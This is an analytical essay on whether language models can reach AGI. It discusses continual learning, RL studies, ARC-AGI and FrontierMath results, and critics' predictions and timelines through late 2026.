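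Repeated updates can also make a model lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If a model lost 1% of some skill with each weekly update, it would have about 59% of that skill left after a year (0.99⁵²). But the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers overestimated this problem because they studied small networks. Large pretrained networks forget less. Developers already train them in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, its inner layers often still hold the information, and retraining the output layer can restore the skill.

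According to the essay, the weakness is instead in how language models build on what they have learned. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have learned far more than any mathematician, but they don't reliably get this benefit when they learn a new field. The SEAL and Synapse results don't show this benefit either, since recalling a passage or an election result is much easier than building one concept on another.

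### Training during use

A more ambitious approach is to keep training a model while it is in use. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published a model that applies the pretraining method to the text it reads, changing some of its weights as it goes. With 3 billion parameters it predicted long texts about as well as an ordinary transformer, and with 128,000 tokens of input it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at finding a single fact hidden in a long text, because it had compressed the text into its weights instead of keeping every word. It also discarded its weight changes before starting each new text.

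Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, try to make such changes permanent. They compare today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness and the last few minutes but can't form new lasting memories. Their model has a chain of memory blocks, each of which updates its weights θ at its own pace. Once every C tokens, a block makes the change

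θ ← θ − (sum over the last C tokens of η × error gradient),

where η sets the size of the steps. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. The fast blocks learn quickly and soon overwrite what they know, while the slow ones keep it for longer.

From time to time the model stops taking input and "sleeps", in two stages:

1. It activates unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. The old parameters stay as they were, which protects the old knowledge.
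2. It "dreams", meaning that it generates practice data by mixing knowledge from different parts of the network, and trains on that.

The model learned to translate into a series of languages it had never seen and lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning led to that ability being lost, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The method also beat an earlier self-editing method at learning facts from documents, and recalled information from inputs of up to 10 million tokens.

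This is the closest of these methods to what Byrnes says is missing, because it makes lasting changes to the weights. Learning a language from scratch is also harder than memorising facts. But people still wrote the rules for when and how the model sleeps, and a network of fixed size presumably runs out of unused parameters eventually. Someone would have to run the model for months on a real job to find out whether it gets better at the job or just remembers more about it.

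### The case that language models will be enough

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, told Patel in May 2025 that existing algorithms could automate most office work without further improvement, provided companies collected enough data on each job. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that longer contexts alone might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

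The best version of this case is that language models have less left to learn than people do, even if they don't learn the same way. A person starting a job knows very little about it, while a model starts with most of what people have written. One reader of Byrnes's post said that AI research still has many "low-hanging fruits" that need hardly any new concepts, because the existing ideas in statistics and machine learning are so well developed. If that is right, language models could automate AI research without continual learning in Byrnes's sense, and the automated researchers could then look for a better learning algorithm.

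Learning could also continue from one release to the next, even if no single model learns for long. Suppose a model can handle 10 million tokens of context, about as much as a talkative person says in a year. It could spend several months learning a job through its context, and developers could then train the next model on the first model's successful work.

Byrnes would object, as he did about running a restaurant, that good training data is hard to get for many jobs. The argument about AI research is harder for him to answer. It makes the dispute depend on whether the last steps to a better algorithm need new concepts, and the people who have to find that algorithm don't yet know whether they do.

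### Does RL create abilities or sharpen them?

The case for sufficiency also relies on RL, because someone has to teach models to do things that their training text doesn't show. Researchers test whether RL does this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

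1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose RL raises p from 5% to 90% on half the problems and lowers it from 1% to zero on the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 16 | 35% | 50% |
| 64 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that a model is far more useful after RL, but that the original can solve more problems given enough attempts. Byrnes cites this study for the claim that models get most of their ability from imitation. On one set of university-level problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before RL than after it, with 128 attempts per problem. The researchers concluded that RL had slightly narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

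Xumeng Wen and colleagues questioned the measurement. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Wen's team counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the models with RL stayed ahead at every number of attempts. However, another language model judged the reasoning and could have made mistakes.

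The Nvidia study by Liu and colleagues found that longer RL let models solve problems they had never solved before. It trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for more than 2,000 RL steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. Lifan Yuan and colleagues found something similar in a cleaner experiment. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it to apply two in a row. Afterwards it could also apply longer sequences, which it had never practised. Fine-tuning on correct examples of the same two-step problems didn't have this effect.

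These findings are fairly consistent. Short RL on problems like those in the training text mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer or better designed RL can teach it to combine skills in ways it couldn't before. The second result shows that "RL only sharpens" is too strong. But the model in Yuan's experiment already knew each operation, so the experiment doesn't show that RL can give a model a new concept such as the matrix, which is what Byrnes doubts. The models in all four studies were also much weaker than those of late 2026 and were trained with much less RL.

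### Researchers who want new ideas but might keep the models

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but goes on to have a worse career than a student who practised for 100 hours. A few days later he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. Byrnes said something similar when he withdrew the word "plateau". Sutskever hasn't explained his alternative in public, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a language model.

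Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because the result will at least be a key component of AGI and could be all of it. But he suspects AGI will also need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. He has named continual learning and long-term planning among the missing abilities. DeepMind also builds world models, so he shares some of LeCun's interests, though not his opinion of language models.

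Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the memory problem to Patel in October 2025. He compared a model's context to working memory and its weights to a hazy recollection of everything it has read. He said people seem to move the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and language models have no similar process. Behrouz and colleagues have tried to provide one. Karpathy also wants models to remember fewer facts, so that they rely more on general ways of solving problems. He thinks RL learns too little from each attempt, because one reward at the end of a long solution reinforces the wrong steps along with the right ones. Even so, he wants to build on pretrained models. He treats pretraining as a rough substitute for what evolution gives an animal.

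In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chang (2026) proposes keeping the language model and adding software to it. He accepts LeCun's view that language models work by fast, automatic association, but thinks people also reason by selecting and checking such associations. The added software would therefore bring out the relevant knowledge, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, keep track of earlier commitments, and determine when to stop.

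His evidence includes a test in which GPT-5.1 followed false hints on mathematics problems 11.4% of the time. A second model then checked its reasoning against its answer and made it try again if the two disagreed. The rate fell to zero, and the combined system still accepted 88% of correct hints. This is a good sign for checking, but Chang reports 100 problems, which can't produce a rate of 11.4% in a single run. He also uses the same figure for a different quantity, the share of failures in which the model had worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one. He doesn't say how many correct hints GPT-5.1 accepted without the checker, so we can't tell whether the checker made it reject more of them.

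Chang also offers a way to test his central claim. Leading models scored at least 96% on questions about what usually goes together, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often, but only 20% to 75% on counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered without it. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Chang predicts that scaling and reinforcement learning alone won't bring the two scores within 10 points of each other, and says his claim is wrong if a model does this without outside software.

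Chang and Byrnes disagree about where memory belongs. Chang wants it in a coordination layer, the software around the model, while Byrnes says that understanding has to be in the weights. But Chang concedes that this software can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. In his example, a child who has often seen cats can learn the word "cat" from four photographs, but may fail to learn "pangolin" from ten because the animal is unfamiliar. Linear algebra would be similarly unfamiliar to Byrnes's imaginary model, so a coordination layer wouldn't help it much.

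### When an extended model stops being a language model

A model with a notebook is clearly still a language model, but it is less clear what to call one that retrains itself every night, learns mostly from rewards, and plans with a separate world model. People who made opposite predictions could both claim that such a system proved them right.

| If this reaches AGI | Supporters of language models | Byrnes |
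|---|---|---|
| A model with fixed weights, notes and a long context | Were right | Was wrong |
| A pretrained model that keeps updating its weights | Would say they were right | Would credit the updating code |
| A system that learns from scratch and consults a language model as a reference book | Were wrong | Was right about the main point |

Much of the disagreement over continual learning falls in the middle row. Byrnes, Hassabis and Google's researchers all expect someone to write code that keeps changing a system's weights in a useful way. If someone does this by starting from a pretrained model, whether to call the result a language model is mostly a matter of terminology.

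Calling a system an extended language model doesn't settle how much of its ability comes from pretraining. Researchers could test this by removing the pretraining, as AlphaGo's developers did when they trained a later version without human games. If the system could still relearn everything from experience, pretraining was only a head start, and Sutton and Byrnes were right about what matters. If it could do almost nothing without pretraining, most of its intelligence came from human text.

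Some disagreements would remain whatever people called the system. Adding memory wouldn't satisfy LeCun, because it doesn't change what a model predicts, or Sutton, who objects to starting from human text. Byrnes's doubt that language models can invent new concepts would be easier to settle, because getting a closed group of them to do so would prove him wrong.

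## How the critics' predictions have fared

Critics of language models have made several predictions that anyone can now check. The table lists the main ones, with results up to 20 November 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result | The critic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong by March 2023 | He now stresses physical skills, such as filling a dishwasher |
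| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about what models could do, partly right about reliability | He says he meant reliability and truthfulness |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one | Right about GPT-5; doubtful about the advance, because reasoning models appeared | He says GPT-5 "came late and fell short" in 2025 |
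| Chollet, June 2024 | Language models recall patterns and can't adapt to new problems | Fair for GPT-4o, wrong for o3 six months later | He credited o3 with a new ability |
| Chollet, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-2 might hold o3 below 30% | Right: o3 scored about 3% | |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No single system will do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2025 | Probably right, though no judges have ruled | |
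| Ruthenis, March 2025 | Models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early; they beat its hardest tier in September 2026 | He had allowed that it might take years |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | RL won't generalise much beyond tasks with easily checked answers | Unsettled | He had said that solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions |
| Chollet, February 2026 | Models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | They took about seven months | He had expected faster progress if companies targeted the test |
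| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Models will need many more actions than people, even in games they can solve | Wrong by September 2026 | ARC Prize reported the failure itself |

### LeCun's table

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example that if you push a table, an object sitting on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text.

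GPT-4 could answer such questions in March 2023. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down in those words, but people have written about trays, carts and tablecloths pulled out from under plates, and a model can apparently work out the answer from those descriptions. The example failed because he underestimated how much a model could infer from text.

Another of LeCun's comparisons in that interview has lasted longer. He thought even the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, which has about 800 million neurons. In 2024, in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asked why machines that seem so clever can't learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in one go. His question is about how fast a machine learns a physical skill, which a written answer about a table doesn't test.

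### Marcus's forecasts and his bet

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. A few months later, Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gave a newer version of GPT-3 questions that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's earlier tests. One question described two trophies on a table and asked how many there would be after someone added another. The newer model got many right. It could also handle similar questions, so its developers hadn't just added Marcus's examples by hand.

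His yearly forecasts have done better, including the one for 2025 that *2025 in AI predictions* records. But he mostly predicts that something difficult won't happen within twelve months, and such forecasts are usually right even when the forecaster is wrong about the reason.

In October 2025 Marcus declared "game over" for the idea that language models were close to AGI. Among other things, he cited an exaggerated claim by people at OpenAI that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Demis Hassabis criticised the claim, and Marcus was right to cite it, but the example was soon out of date. By July 2026 Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, could describe refuting an Erdős conjecture as easy for the latest models.

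Marcus's most useful prediction is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
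4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

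For the seventh, eighth and ninth tasks, the AI must have little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. He accepted those odds because he was confident, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's probability from them.

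The judges may allow some tailoring to each task, up to about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. But ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

Even if AI could do all seven other tasks, Brundage would still need it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. So he could lose the bet even if language models did most office work. Marcus could lose and still be right about robots, because the bet excludes physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Early on, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030.

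### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's tests are the best record of what critics expected, because he designed each one around something he thought current systems did badly.

In each ARC-AGI-1 (2019) puzzle, as in the earlier one with blue and red squares, the solver has to find the rule behind a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to know whether a system could work out a rule it had never seen. Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that people solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average.

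ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or give a symbol a meaning that holds only in that puzzle. For example, a key in one corner might show that shapes with one hole should become red and shapes with two holes blue. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts. The average participant scored about 60%.

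ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a grid and has a few actions to try, but must work out what they do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later ones add new rules. People with no previous experience solved all 135 games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* classes the first two ARC-AGI tests as measures of "passive" intelligence, because the solver has all the information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to find information by playing.

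The third test also has an unusual scoring system, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. At launch, the score for a level was

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, and later levels counted for more. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scored 25%. If it took 100, it scored 1%. Thinking was free, because only actions that changed the game counted.

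A model that solved every level but took 26% more actions than the human would score about 62.7%, so the score isn't the percentage of games solved. Alberto made this mistake in July, when he took a score of 7.8% to mean that a model had solved fewer than one game in ten.

### From 5% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly at first, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). When Chollet launched a prize for the puzzles in June 2024, he regarded such models as systems that had memorised millions of patterns, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. That month Patel asked him whether a model that solved 80% of the puzzles would be AGI. Chollet thought it quite possibly would be, though he really wanted to see that score from a model trained only on basic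 knowledge.

Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles and a great deal of other data, so it didn't meet Chollet's stricter condition. Chollet said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating, but he didn't call o3 AGI. He also expected ARC-AGI-2 to be hard for o3, which scored 3.0% on it in May 2025.

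*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. Many of the best entries used "refinement loops", which propose an answer or a program, check it against the examples, and revise it. By then ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems as important an invention as language models, but still thought AGI needed new ideas. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

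ARC-AGI-3 went faster still:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated, but probably not the standard one |

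(The Decoder's launch report had 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize revised the figures in April.)

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 is therefore a jump from 7.8% to 62.7%, which it still considers enormous.

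That is the right figure for comparing models from different companies, but anyone judging what a finished AI system can do has good reason to include its memory. The adapter contains no strategy specific to these games. By contrast, in an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built for one game and scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Astra seems to have mainly lacked memory with the standard harness. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 35.2% without the adapter. This is evidence against the view that a model with fixed weights can't learn something new, because Astra learned the rules of each game from its own experiments. But it didn't have to remember them for weeks or use them to learn a second subject, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of continual learning that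 Byrnes has in mind.

### What each side concludes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test and has effectively reached human parity. ARC Prize agrees about the number of actions, since Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median among people who finished the level, which is easier to beat than the second-best result out of ten. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

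The 99.9% run compares less well with humans on cost. It cost almost $19,000, which would be about $140 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. Case and Danger put the cost of their symbolic search program at $0.000035 for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though it solves far fewer of them.

Critics can also point to how Astra played. It wrote down the rules of a game in a compact algebraic shorthand and planned with them. With a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for the maze game, including ones for finding routes, combat and predicting the patrols. This is fairly close to what Chollet said a general system would have to do. In October 2026 ARC Prize described the leading systems as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. But the result supports Chollet's account of what reasoning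 requires more than his approach to building it, because these systems extend language models, while his company is trying to replace deep learning altogether.

Chollet had written in February 2026 that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise quickly if large companies targeted the test, as they had with ARC-AGI-2. That would make a high score less impressive. But in April he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Outsiders can't see how much OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from targeting the test and how much from progress towards AGI.

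In the November results, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Two models can therefore be about equally good at the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and differ greatly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Either the games test a separate ability or some companies have prepared for them much more than others. Different harnesses may also account for part of the gap.

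ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is the closest thing to a statement of his current view. It describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation and a clear step up in what the best models can do, but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. Mike Knoop, his co-founder, says they "lack evidence" to call it AGI yet. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. In late 2024 Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, much depends on whether the next test is as easy for people as the last three were.

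A perfect benchmark score doesn't make a model dependable. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but that users complained about its faults.

### Mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems, written by mathematicians, whose answers a computer can check. The hardest, in Tier 4, are close to research level. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the one problem left that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between the two tests, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

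Companies' own figures also call for some caution. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five numbers had changed. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model dropped from 87.8% to 78%, and Astra's listed rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

The rise in mathematics is a problem for Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis expected models to solve FrontierMath early because he didn't think it was very hard. At the end of 2025 the best models were still solving only about 40% of its easier tiers, so he had been too optimistic about them. But he also expected that longer chains of reasoning wouldn't lead to mathematics "being solved", and said he wouldn't know what to predict if they did. Saturating a set of problems with known answers isn't the same as solving mathematics, but OpenAI also says that Astra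 has helped to solve long-standing open problems, which is closer to the case he said he couldn't make predictions about.

Ruthenis predicted that later GPT models would bring only small improvements and meaningless jumps on benchmarks. By "GPT-6" he meant a model about 10,000 times the size of an earlier one, which he thought companies might train by 2029. OpenAI has used the name for a different model, GPT-6 Astra, so its results don't settle his prediction. His description of game-playing agents that get stuck in loops and escape only by accident is easier to check, and it no longer fits the best models on ARC-AGI-3.

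METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models available when Ruthenis was writing. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

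METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, since it has too few tasks that long. Its collection had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. Ruthenis had noted in 2025 that METR's tasks were tidier than real work. Even so, agents in early 2026 were writing programs as large as web browsers and compilers, imperfectly but better than most people had expected. Ruthenis's claim that software agents break down once the code gets complicated enough may still be true, but the code now has to be much more complicated before that happens.

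### Where the critics still have a case

The best recent evidence for the critics comes from a test of agents doing AI research. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question, but the original authors rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. The result still fits what Ruthenis and Byrnes would expect, because the agents could do the work that a computer can check but fell short on the work that needs judgement.

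OpenAI's own figures show a similar weakness. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs help that often can still be very useful, but nobody could leave it to run a project unsupervised.

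Some creative work is also still out of reach. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one forecaster's list, found that no model could turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired game in the genre. (Two language models helped to judge this, so it is weak evidence, although they had little reason to be hard on AI.)

Of LeCun's examples, those about household robots have held up best. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a robot for the home. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a person was controlling it remotely, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. But some evidence counts against his view. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence had shown a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it, with some mistakes, using software built on a language model that also takes images.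 Both demonstrations are more than a year old, so robots may have improved since.

LeCun's claims about driving are harder to judge. In 2022 he spoke of self-driving cars as something we didn't have, but by 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, which contradicts his claim that machines couldn't drive properly. His claim that they learn to drive much less efficiently than people still holds, because Waymo's cars have had vastly more practice than the 20 hours a teenager needs. They also use special sensors and detailed maps, and work only in certain areas.

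### Which critics a result could refute

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that some people expect AGI to take a long time because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but don't think they are a good measure of progress toward AGI. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the first view but hardly any evidence against the second.

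Marcus runs the greatest risk of being proved wrong, because judges will decide his bet on a fixed date. LeCun was equally specific in 2022 and turned out to be wrong. His present view would be hard to defend if a robot controlled by a language model could learn new household jobs about as fast as a child. Chollet publishes tests that his opponents can pass, and they have now passed three. In 2024 he also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing attention and money away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated this claim in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* a month after Astra's results, but it can't be tested because nobody can observe what researchers would have built without ChatGPT.

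Sutton predicts that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. A high score for a language model doesn't refute this, since his alternative could still do better later. Byrnes predicts only that language models will have lasting gaps, like those of his chess engines, and a model could score near the maximum on every test in this section without closing them. The open problems in mathematics come closest to testing whether models can invent useful concepts, but a new proof may rely entirely on ideas that mathematicians already had, so someone would have to examine the proofs for new concepts.

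Ruthenis put about 20% on the possibility that people could rig up something capable of rapid self-improvement from language models. In the comments on his post, a reader asked what would change his mind, then complained that his list of signs, which included playing Pokémon successfully at the first attempt and solving coding, amounted to waiting for AGI. Another reader defended him, arguing that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, so an easier milestone might have misled him. But this reader accepted that critics who choose only very hard milestones may not notice AGI approaching until it has almost arrived.

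One long-time sceptic argued for years that models can't get by on in-context learning and need to change their weights. He still thinks so, but in a discussion with Byrnes he wrote that following this idea to its obvious conclusions had, on the whole, made his predictions worse. He now leans slightly towards betting that small changes, such as fine-tuning a model from time to time or training it on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. He may well be right about what the models lack, but this helped him very little in predicting how easily developers could add it.

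## How soon another route could succeed

Most researchers who want something beyond today's language models have given a date or probability for reaching their goal, but their goals differ.

| Researcher | Date or odds | What has to exist by then | Other statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | At least a decade, possibly much longer (2024) | Human-level AI | "Clearly not in the next 5 years" (2023) |
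| Sutton | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never (about 2015) | Designed beings as intelligent as people | Same odds for 2030 and 2040 in 2025 |
| Silver | A goal without a year (2026) | Superintelligence | |
| Chollet | About 5 years (2025) | A machine that learns as efficiently as people | About 10 years, before that |
| Marcus | Not by the end of 2029 (2022) | AGI, judged by five tasks | "Not imminent" (2025) |
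| Hawkins | A few years, if things go well (undated) | A machine that thinks like a person | |
| Byrnes | No single year | Brain-like AGI | Wants preparation to start now even if AGI is decades away |
| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years (2025) | A system that learns as well as a person and then overtakes people | |
| Hassabis | 5 to 10 years (January 2026) | Human-level AGI | Same range in 2025 |

In *Creating Human-level AI*, an undated set of slides, Sutton gave a 25% chance that by 2030 people would understand intelligence well enough to design beings like themselves. The slides must date from about 2015, because he described deep learning's big successes as two or three years old. He gave the same odds for 2030 and 2040 in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* (2025), which cites cheaper computing as the reason. The 25% chance covered fifteen years in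 2015, or about 2% a year, but only five years in 2025, or nearly 6% a year. Either Sutton had become more optimistic about the near future or he hadn't reworked the numbers.

In the slides, Sutton also extended a steady trend in the strength of Go programs to forecast a computer world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

LeCun's forecasts have been fairly consistent. DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) quotes a LinkedIn post in which he ruled out AGI in the next five years. The forecast list *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that he later said, while still at Meta, that it would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reported his view as at least a decade. He has also said that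 reaching it in five to ten years would require all his plans to succeed without unexpected obstacles, which he thinks almost certainly won't happen.

LeCun's most pessimistic answer is about superintelligence, a harder goal than human-level intelligence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. Human-level intelligence, as he describes it, is still demanding. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he listed understanding the physical world, planning a sequence of actions, and reasoning that may take a long time.

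Hassabis gave his range at Davos (Fortune, 2026), and Sutskever gave his to Patel. Marcus's date comes from a $100,000 bet he offered Elon Musk, who never accepted it. Silver's investors Huang and Lin describe his company's mission as making "first contact with superintelligence", which is a goal that doesn't include when he expects to reach it.

Several of these dates aren't really forecasts of when another route will succeed. Hassabis thinks scaled-up language models will at least be part of AGI, and Sutskever hasn't said what his system will contain. Chollet reportedly gives his own company's approach a 10% to 15% chance of success. If he also expects AGI in about five years, he must mostly expect somebody else's method to produce it.

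### Nine more years, or sixteen

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the wait for another advance as large as the transformer or deep learning without relying on anyone's research plan. He took the time the field has already waited and applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

The reasoning behind the rule is simple. Suppose the whole wait between two advances is T years, and we are looking at it from a random point. The fraction that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. We will wait at least x more years if T is at least t + x, which means that the fraction passed is at most t/(t + x). The chance of that is

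t / (t + x).

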